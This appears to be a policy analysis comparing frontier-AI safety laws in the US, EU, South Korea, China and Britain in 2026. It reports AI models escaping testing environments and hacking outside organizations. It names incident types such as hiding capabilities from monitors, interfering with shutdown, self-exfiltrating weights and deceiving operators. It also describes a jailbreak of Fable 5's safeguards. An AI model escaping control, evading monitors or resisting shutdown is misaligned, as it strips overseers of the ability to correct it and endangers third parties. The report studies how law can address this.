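The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. It would therefore create a binding safety power and limit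 improvised uses of other powers, such as the export letter the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June.

Unlike the chip controls, regulations under the FRONTIER Act would require public notice and comment, so a later administration couldn't drop them quickly. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, the same flaw that critics found in SB 1047. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

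The July bill's preemption section, which would override state laws, has no end date. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that the override would last three years, but that period comes from the June draft. The July section would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. California could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't new because the law is already in force. But a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so a court might have to decide.

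### Loss of control in a homeland security law

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require large developers to be able to cut off users' access to a model and shut it down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and developers that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

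The incidents that would trigger this power concern the model's own behavior, such as hiding a capability from monitors, interfering with a shutdown or causing at least ten deaths that nobody intended. None of them has to involve a hostile actor, yet the bill would put the duty into the Homeland Security Act and have the secretary consult the Director of National Intelligence. Its supporters also mixed the two framings. Lieu's office (2026) quoted one who called shutdown powers "a national security necessity" and others who talked only about human control. The bill is the clearest attempt in Congress to give a pure safety rule the enforcement powers of a security rule.

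The definition of an incident may be both too broad and too narrow. It covers any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which, read literally, could include minor everyday failures. But it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the Hugging Face break-in took place during an internal evaluation. Lawyers could argue that a hack of another company's systems is no longer testing in a controlled environment, but it is odd for a bill to leave doubt about the incident that its sponsors cited. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it counts loss of control as an incident whether or not it happens in a test, and lets the government restrict a model's internal use.

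Lieu has also acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to a statement on his office's website, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*.

### Testing before release, with two justifications

The other two bills would have the government examine models before release. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would look for loss of control, "scheming behavior" (a system deceiving its operators) and use by foreign adversaries. The bill also mentions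 national security, civil liberties and jobs, so senators with different worries could support it.

The penalties are severe, but the bill sets no minimum test score. A developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly on the tests, and the department would report its findings to the developer and to Congress. Hawley has described the bill as adding process to tests that the administration already does informally.

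Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued for binding rules on security grounds. When Trump signed the voluntary order on frontier models in June, Gottheimer's office (2026) complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on September 18 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would make developers give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release. The agency would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to Mills, who does not list loss of control among the purposes of the checks.

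The Hawley-Blumenthal and Gottheimer-Lawler bills are the closest Congress has to similar proposals with different framings, and neither has passed. Security framing was evidently not enough to pass a binding rule on American developers quickly. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the Gottheimer-Lawler bill was less than three months old in early December and Congress had been in recess for much of that time.

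Putting security agencies in charge also has drawbacks for supporters of safety rules. Trahan said in September that the FRONTIER Act would give responsibility to the Commerce Department, where the public could watch, rather than leave it "buried inside the national security apparatus".

### Developers who ask for rules, and their opponents

In June 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The New York Times* against the proposed ten-year halt on state laws and for a federal transparency standard. He called for binding rules again in June 2026. On September 9, OpenAI asked Congress to impose a list of requirements on frontier developers, including itself. The list included common testing protocols, monitoring for misalignment, and "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates" that a model would have to pass before release, as reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national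 AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The gates are stricter than anything in SB 53. OpenAI also backed four California bills and called its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states build a standard that Congress later adopts.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and large developers can afford audits that would strain smaller rivals. This is a good reason to examine the details of OpenAI's proposals, but it doesn't make them bad, and the size thresholds in the FRONTIER Act would spare most small companies its most expensive duties. A developer may also sincerely want a rule that binds its competitors, because it can lose customers to them if it delays a model for testing.

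That month, several current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the warnings revived the existing bills. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on theirs, citing the recent hacks by rogue agents.

Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and warned that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China. Trump called the danger from AI a hoax and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected the word "hoax", wanted industry to write standards first and Congress to then put some of them into law.

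Johnson's argument about China has some force against a long general pause, but none of these bills would impose one. The FRONTIER Act would let officials stop a particular model for a limited time if they issued a written finding, which the developer could challenge. Its other duties might take a large developer some weeks and cost a small fraction of its budget, though nobody has measured this. To defend self-regulation, Johnson also has to explain why a company would slow down alone if its rivals could carry on.

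Trump's point about existing powers has some merit, since the Commerce Department had blocked two Anthropic models in June without any new law. But it did so under export controls, and the government would struggle to use those to require routine safety tests of a model sold only to Americans.

Opponents of the bills included people who wanted stronger rules as well as people who thought the bills went too far. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and some safety advocates disliked the FRONTIER Act for the same reason. Dislike of safety framing alone therefore doesn't explain Congress's failure to act in 2026.

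### What the November election changed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on November 3. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reported 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, but mainly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The result gives Congress less of a mandate to address loss of control over AI than to address those issues.

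The new Congress meets in January, and any bill that the old one hasn't passed by then has to start again. Johnson will no longer decide what reaches the House floor. But most Senate bills still need 60 votes, so 55 Democrats voting together would need five Republicans to join them. Trump can also veto a bill, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Hawley and the Republican sponsors of the House bills show that some Republican votes are available, but an override would take far more. The Democrats also have to settle their dispute over preemption, which divided Trahan from the party's AI commission.

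The new majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask developers how they test models before release and monitor them afterward. It advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, since an executive may have to explain under oath why the company broke one.

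## Binding model rules in Europe, South Korea and China

The European Union, South Korea and China all have binding rules for AI developers, while the United States has no federal safety law for frontier models. The EU's rules are the strongest evidence against the claim that states resist binding rules framed as safety, because they cover loss of control and carry large fines. South Korea's rules are mild so far. China's are strict, but many of them protect political order.

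### The EU's duties on advanced models

Most of the EU's AI Act, which has applied in stages since 2025, concerns systems with a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants. Articles 51 to 55 cover general-purpose models and put the heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

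The EU's training-compute threshold for stricter duties is a tenth of California's. The US Treasury uses the same threshold as this safety law in a security rule, which forbids Americans to invest in Chinese developers of models above it. DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of that compute, so the Commission would have to designate the model to bring it under the stricter duties. A developer whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, but can argue that the model is an exception.

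Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model has systemic risk, Article 55 also requires its developer to test it with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

Developers must address risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control under the EU AI Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Some of these risks require an adversary, but loss of control doesn't, so the Act is at least partly a safety rule.

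Independent experts drafted a code of practice that fills in the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. For example, a developer that signs the code agrees to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show the Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

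The duties on models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

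### Why the EU regulates AI as a product

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and modeled it on EU product law, under which a manufacturer must show that a machine or a toy is safe before selling it. According to the first recital (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2024/1689*, 2024), the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace diverging national rules with common ones.

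EU lawmakers could hardly have framed the Act as national security, because the EU's treaties leave that to the member states. They instead used their power over the internal market to write a market law. President Biden used his power over defense production to make developers report safety tests. In both cases, the available legal power seems to have determined the framing, which makes it harder to argue that the framing determined whether the rule was binding.

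European governments also resisted binding model rules when they had companies of their own to protect. The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act contained no duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament pressed for them after ChatGPT's release, but in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The compromise kept the duties binding but applied the strictest only to the most capable models, and Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024.

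### Delays and the first investigations

In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the Act through an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). The start date for duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028. According to the preamble, compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

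The amendment added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. It took about eight months to pass, even though lawmakers were hurrying to beat the August deadline. The US Commerce Department loosened its chip controls with a rule that took effect the day it was published.

The first enforcement cases concern two escapes from testing in the summer of 2026: OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three outside organizations. The Commission began sending formal questions to AI developers in August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office, which enforces the model rules for the Commission, judged them insufficient. On December 4,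 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defense is probably the exemption for research. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models at that stage. OpenAI's report, quoted by Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, found that an "internal-only research model" played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews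 it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service by its developer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who conceded that the Commission would not police testing itself but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to that of a virus from a laboratory.

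The Act's wording partly supports the Commission. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and the research exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does intentionally, so the definition fits an accidental escape poorly. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering models that a company uses only internally, and the objections to them.

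*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's view that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. It also reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to file a required report on another escape from testing, in May. That finding assumes that the reporting duty covers tests. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the companies win, the EU will have binding rules on loss of control that don't cover the stage at which these models escaped.

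### Exemptions for security and defense

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company runs them. The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only military systems. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) traced the broader exemption through more than 100 documents from meetings of member states' ambassadors. In November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defense "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. A source in the European Parliament called the fight "one of the toughest" and said Parliament had lost it.

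artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the official reasons, which include the member states' responsibility for their own security and the role of international law in military matters. These reasons don't explain why the exemption also covers private companies. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) points out that the Court of Justice had ruled in 2020 that EU law still applies when a government obliges private companies to help protect national security. Governments first tried to get around that ruling in a draft privacy law in 2021, then put nearly the same wording into the AI Act.

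The exemption may be narrower in practice. A system that the police also use for ordinary law enforcement has to comply, and so does a general-purpose model that a developer sells to both the public and a defense ministry. European data protection law still limits what the agencies' suppliers can do with personal data.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a similar exemption in its AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The organization's 1949 statute already excludes national defense from its remit, but its members chose to exempt national security as well. Verfassungsblog attributes that choice to the same governments' wish to keep their freedom to act. The exemption is harder to justify there than in the EU, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such general exemption. The AI convention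 does require exempt activities to respect international law, including human rights. The United States, which took part as an observer, also won governments some freedom over how to apply the convention to private companies. The convention is legally binding on states that ratify it, but it sets no penalty for violations.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, and the law took effect on January 22, 2026. Much of it promotes the AI industry. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) groups it with the EU's AI Act and a Vietnamese law as laws that regulate AI as a product.

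South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. These duties apply even where no adversary is involved. A government decree limits them to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet further conditions. When the law took effect, officials said no existing system met all of these criteria. Other parts of the Act cover "high-impact" uses, such as medical care and lending, and require companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI.

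The maximum fine under South Korea's Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company that violates the duties on powerful systems can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the violation. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year and to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. The Act is binding by the definition used here, but the fine is trivial for a frontier developer. Like the EU, South Korea exempts AI that serves only national defense or security.

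South Korea's near-unanimous vote shows that framing AI rules as safety doesn't have to provoke resistance. But the law imposed a light burden and included support for industry, and the companies most likely to reach its threshold first were American. South Korean legislators gave up less by passing the law than members of Congress would by imposing the EU's fines on American companies.

### China's filing system

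China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion must first assess the service's security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. In practice, this filing works much like a license, because the company submits its model for testing and waits for officials to accept it before launch. Officials had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. These numbers count services, and several services can run on the same model.

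Companies prepare for the assessment with a technical standard that lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, religion, sex, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Theft of trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, privacy or reputation |
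| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information |

A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions. When assessors check a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. The 5 percent limit discourages companies from making the model refuse all questions about politics. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials rely on it when they decide whether to accept a filing.

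This is a safety regime for some of the listed risks but not others. False medical information, for example, is a safety harm. Incitement to subversion is a security harm if a hostile group uses the chatbot to spread it, but the rule also applies if the chatbot produces it unprompted. In that case there is no adversary, and the harm is to the government's authority rather than to anyone's health or property. It therefore seems better to treat content control as a separate category. Most of the 31 risks are ordinary consumer and civil harms, but the political ones come first and best explain why the rules apply to services that could influence public opinion.

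Alignment gets much weaker treatment. The 2024 edition of the standard included a warning for developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, but no test for these behaviors. The government's AI safety framework also covers loss of control but isn't binding. The safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies made in December 2024 are voluntary. The Interim Measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't cover a model that escaped during internal testing.

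China is only a partial counterexample. It shows that a government can require tests of hundreds of models before release without destroying its AI industry, which weakens the argument that such tests would let a rival take the lead. But its binding rules focus on harms such as threats to political stability, while its measures on loss of control are largely voluntary. This partly resembles the American pattern, but the Chinese government imposes strict duties on its own developers.

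### British promises and summit commitments

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the promise that July in vaguer terms. By December 2026 the government had not passed such a law. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security, but the institute still tests unreleased models only by agreement with their developers. Britain adopted the security framing without making the tests compulsory, which counts against the claim that states accept binding AI rules when they are framed as security.

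International summits have also produced only promises. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and promised not to develop or release any model they couldn't keep within them. No government can penalize a company for breaking this promise, and each company sets its own thresholds.

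The Paris summit in February 2025 put more weight on innovation, and the United States and Britain refused to sign even its non-binding statement. A British spokesperson said the statement did not sufficiently address national security. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration after the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

The Seoul promises still influenced later laws. The EU's code of practice and SB 53 both require developers to write safety frameworks. Several companies already had them, so legislators could make an existing practice mandatory with little added burden.

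### How far the American pattern extends

| Rules | Main duty on model developers | Maximum penalty | Treatment of state security uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Exempt if exclusive |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Manage risks and report to the ministry | 30 million won | Exempt if exclusive |
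| China's Interim Measures | Pass an assessment before public release | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws | Outside the rules unless offered to the public |
| Seoul commitments | Publish and follow a safety framework | None | Not addressed |

The EU and South Korea passed binding safety duties by large majorities, so resistance to such rules is not general. In the US, the federal government has refused to create a regulator for frontier models, tried to override state laws and repealed Biden's reporting duty. But California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, so Americans probably do not simply reject safety as a reason for regulation. Britain has delayed binding rules and left safety duties voluntary, even though its government does not share the US government's hostility to regulation.

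Governments generally seem to exempt their own security services from AI rules. The EU, South Korea and the Council of Europe all did so, and France fought harder for that exemption than for most other parts of the EU AI Act. Governments have also been unwilling to accept penalties under an international agreement on AI, whether its supporters frame it as safety or security.

The European and South Korean laws are weaker evidence than the votes suggest, because much of their cost falls on American companies. But California and China regulate developers based on their own territory, so costs to foreign companies can't be the whole explanation. The EU also had not fined any developer under its model rules by early December 2026. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would bring American pressure that the Commission has not yet faced in a case under these rules.

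## June 2026: a voluntary review order and a compulsory export letter

In June 2026 the Trump administration took two actions out of worry that the newest AI models could help people break into computers. On June 2 the president signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their models before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreigner use two of its models. The administration presented both as national security measures, but only the second was binding. Because the two actions addressed much the same danger and were framed in much the same way, they are the closest thing in the American record to a test of whether security framing makes a rule binding.

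### The draft that Trump shelved in May

The worry began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, and they used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

Trump planned to sign an executive order on such models on May 21 but called off the ceremony that day. Under the draft, which Gizmodo printed in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, developers "would be able to" give the government access for up to 90 days. The draft ruled out mandatory licensing in the same words as the signed order. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two texts nearly identical, apart from the cut from 90 days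 to 30. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* wrongly reported that the June order made the draft's mandatory 90-day review voluntary. Some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", which may explain the error.

Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Cai (2026) reported in *Trump's unsigned AI executive order* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned that voluntary reviews could one day become mandatory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order, according to Lennett. The order was framed entirely as security and placed no duties on developers, but it nearly failed because its opponents expected duties to follow.

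### What the signed order left open

In the Federal Register text, the disclaimer in section 3(c) says only that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. The order therefore did not rule out the Commerce Department using export controls on a model.

The order also didn't settle what the government would do if a review found a model dangerous. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) had reported the same gap in the draft. The classified benchmarks measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that deceived its developers but had only mediocre hacking ability would not qualify for review.

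### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that detect requests about hacking and pass them to an older, weaker model. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak for these safeguards.

For *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) interviewed people on various sides to reconstruct what followed. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) instead treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the export letter. Herrera and Nolan's order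 of events seems more likely, because Sacks also said that Anthropic refused a request before the government turned to export controls.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

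The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

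Anthropic has an interest in downplaying the jailbreak, and the government has kept its own assessment private. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked who did the analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the letter and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

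The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the letter. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. If that was the main concern, the letter was a fairly conventional attempt to control who could get a dangerous tool, and the jailbreak only triggered it.

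### The legal theory, step by step

To apply export law to a foreign customer who types a question into Fable 5, the Commerce Department has to establish that

1. it can impose a license requirement on one company by private letter,
2. the danger is one that the law lets it address in this way,
3. the model is "technology" that export rules cover,
4. giving a foreigner access to the model counts as exporting it.

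The department has solid authority to send the private letter. It regularly sends "is informed" letters to chip companies, and Kessler told the committee that these letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications.

The stated danger is harder to defend. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the two provisions the letter relied on was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which covers the risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that fear a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreigner. The department could reply that a Chinese spy can open an account by posing as a Canadian, but that argument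 would justify worldwide restrictions on almost any online service a spy might want to use.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a company that it needs a license. But the section, which the department had avoided when it restricted chips in 2022, requires agencies to identify the technology through a process that includes public notice. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

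Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the model's weights fit this definition best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Mayer Brown notes that the letter never identified the items the models were supposedly needed for. The department also didn't rely on the Biden administration's control on model weights, which it had stopped enforcing.

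Access counts as an export only if it "releases" technology. When someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Foreign persons include anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If an engineer from India on a temporary visa handles the weights of Mythos 5 while working at Anthropic in San Francisco, Anthropic has arguably exported the weights to India. The letter covered such employees, and Rozenshtein points out that it might have shut out some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

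Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the most careful argument that answering a customer's prompt releases no technology. The customer sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the design or the source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology and that potential access isn't enough. Under its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, using cloud software remotely was not an export.

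The department's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover that version. If the chance of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing ordinary software a release, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a model one.

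Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an individual answer might count as technology, for example if it explained how to build a hacking tool that export rules already cover. This would avoid the problem of release, because the customer clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models, not a category of answers. The government would therefore have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were so weak that only a complete ban could stop the dangerous answers. The legal case would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

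Congress also seems to have doubted that the department had this power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January partly because export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech. The legal theory behind the letter looks weak for ordinary customers but much stronger for foreign employees who work with the weights.

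### The case for acting first

The government's defenders rely mostly on urgency. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes a quick, sweeping suspension as the cautious choice because officials can stop exports first and argue about technical details later. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests. Officials might restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something that other available models don't, or they might restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defense assumes the narrower test. The argument for the broader one is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

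That argument is convincing for published weights, but less so for a model that ran on Anthropic's own servers and that the company switched off in under five hours. An attacker could still have done damage before the shutdown, but a short warning period with real technical discussion would have added little risk if other public models could already do the same thing.

No court ruled on these questions. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers, but dropped the case once access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Anthropic never sued over the letter. The department can therefore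 use the same legal theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter won't know whether a court would uphold it.

### How the models came back

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of trusted organizations, including their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, presumably because the government could vet its users. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

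In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Breaking these promises carries no automatic penalty, but the department could respond with another letter. Commerce used a binding security power to obtain voluntary commitments, many of which a safety regulator would ask for, such as testing before release.

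### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI was about to release its next model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were still offline. On June 26 it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

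In early August the administration finished the review framework that the June order had called for and went through it with invited companies. People briefed on the meetings described its main terms to Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework*:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly.
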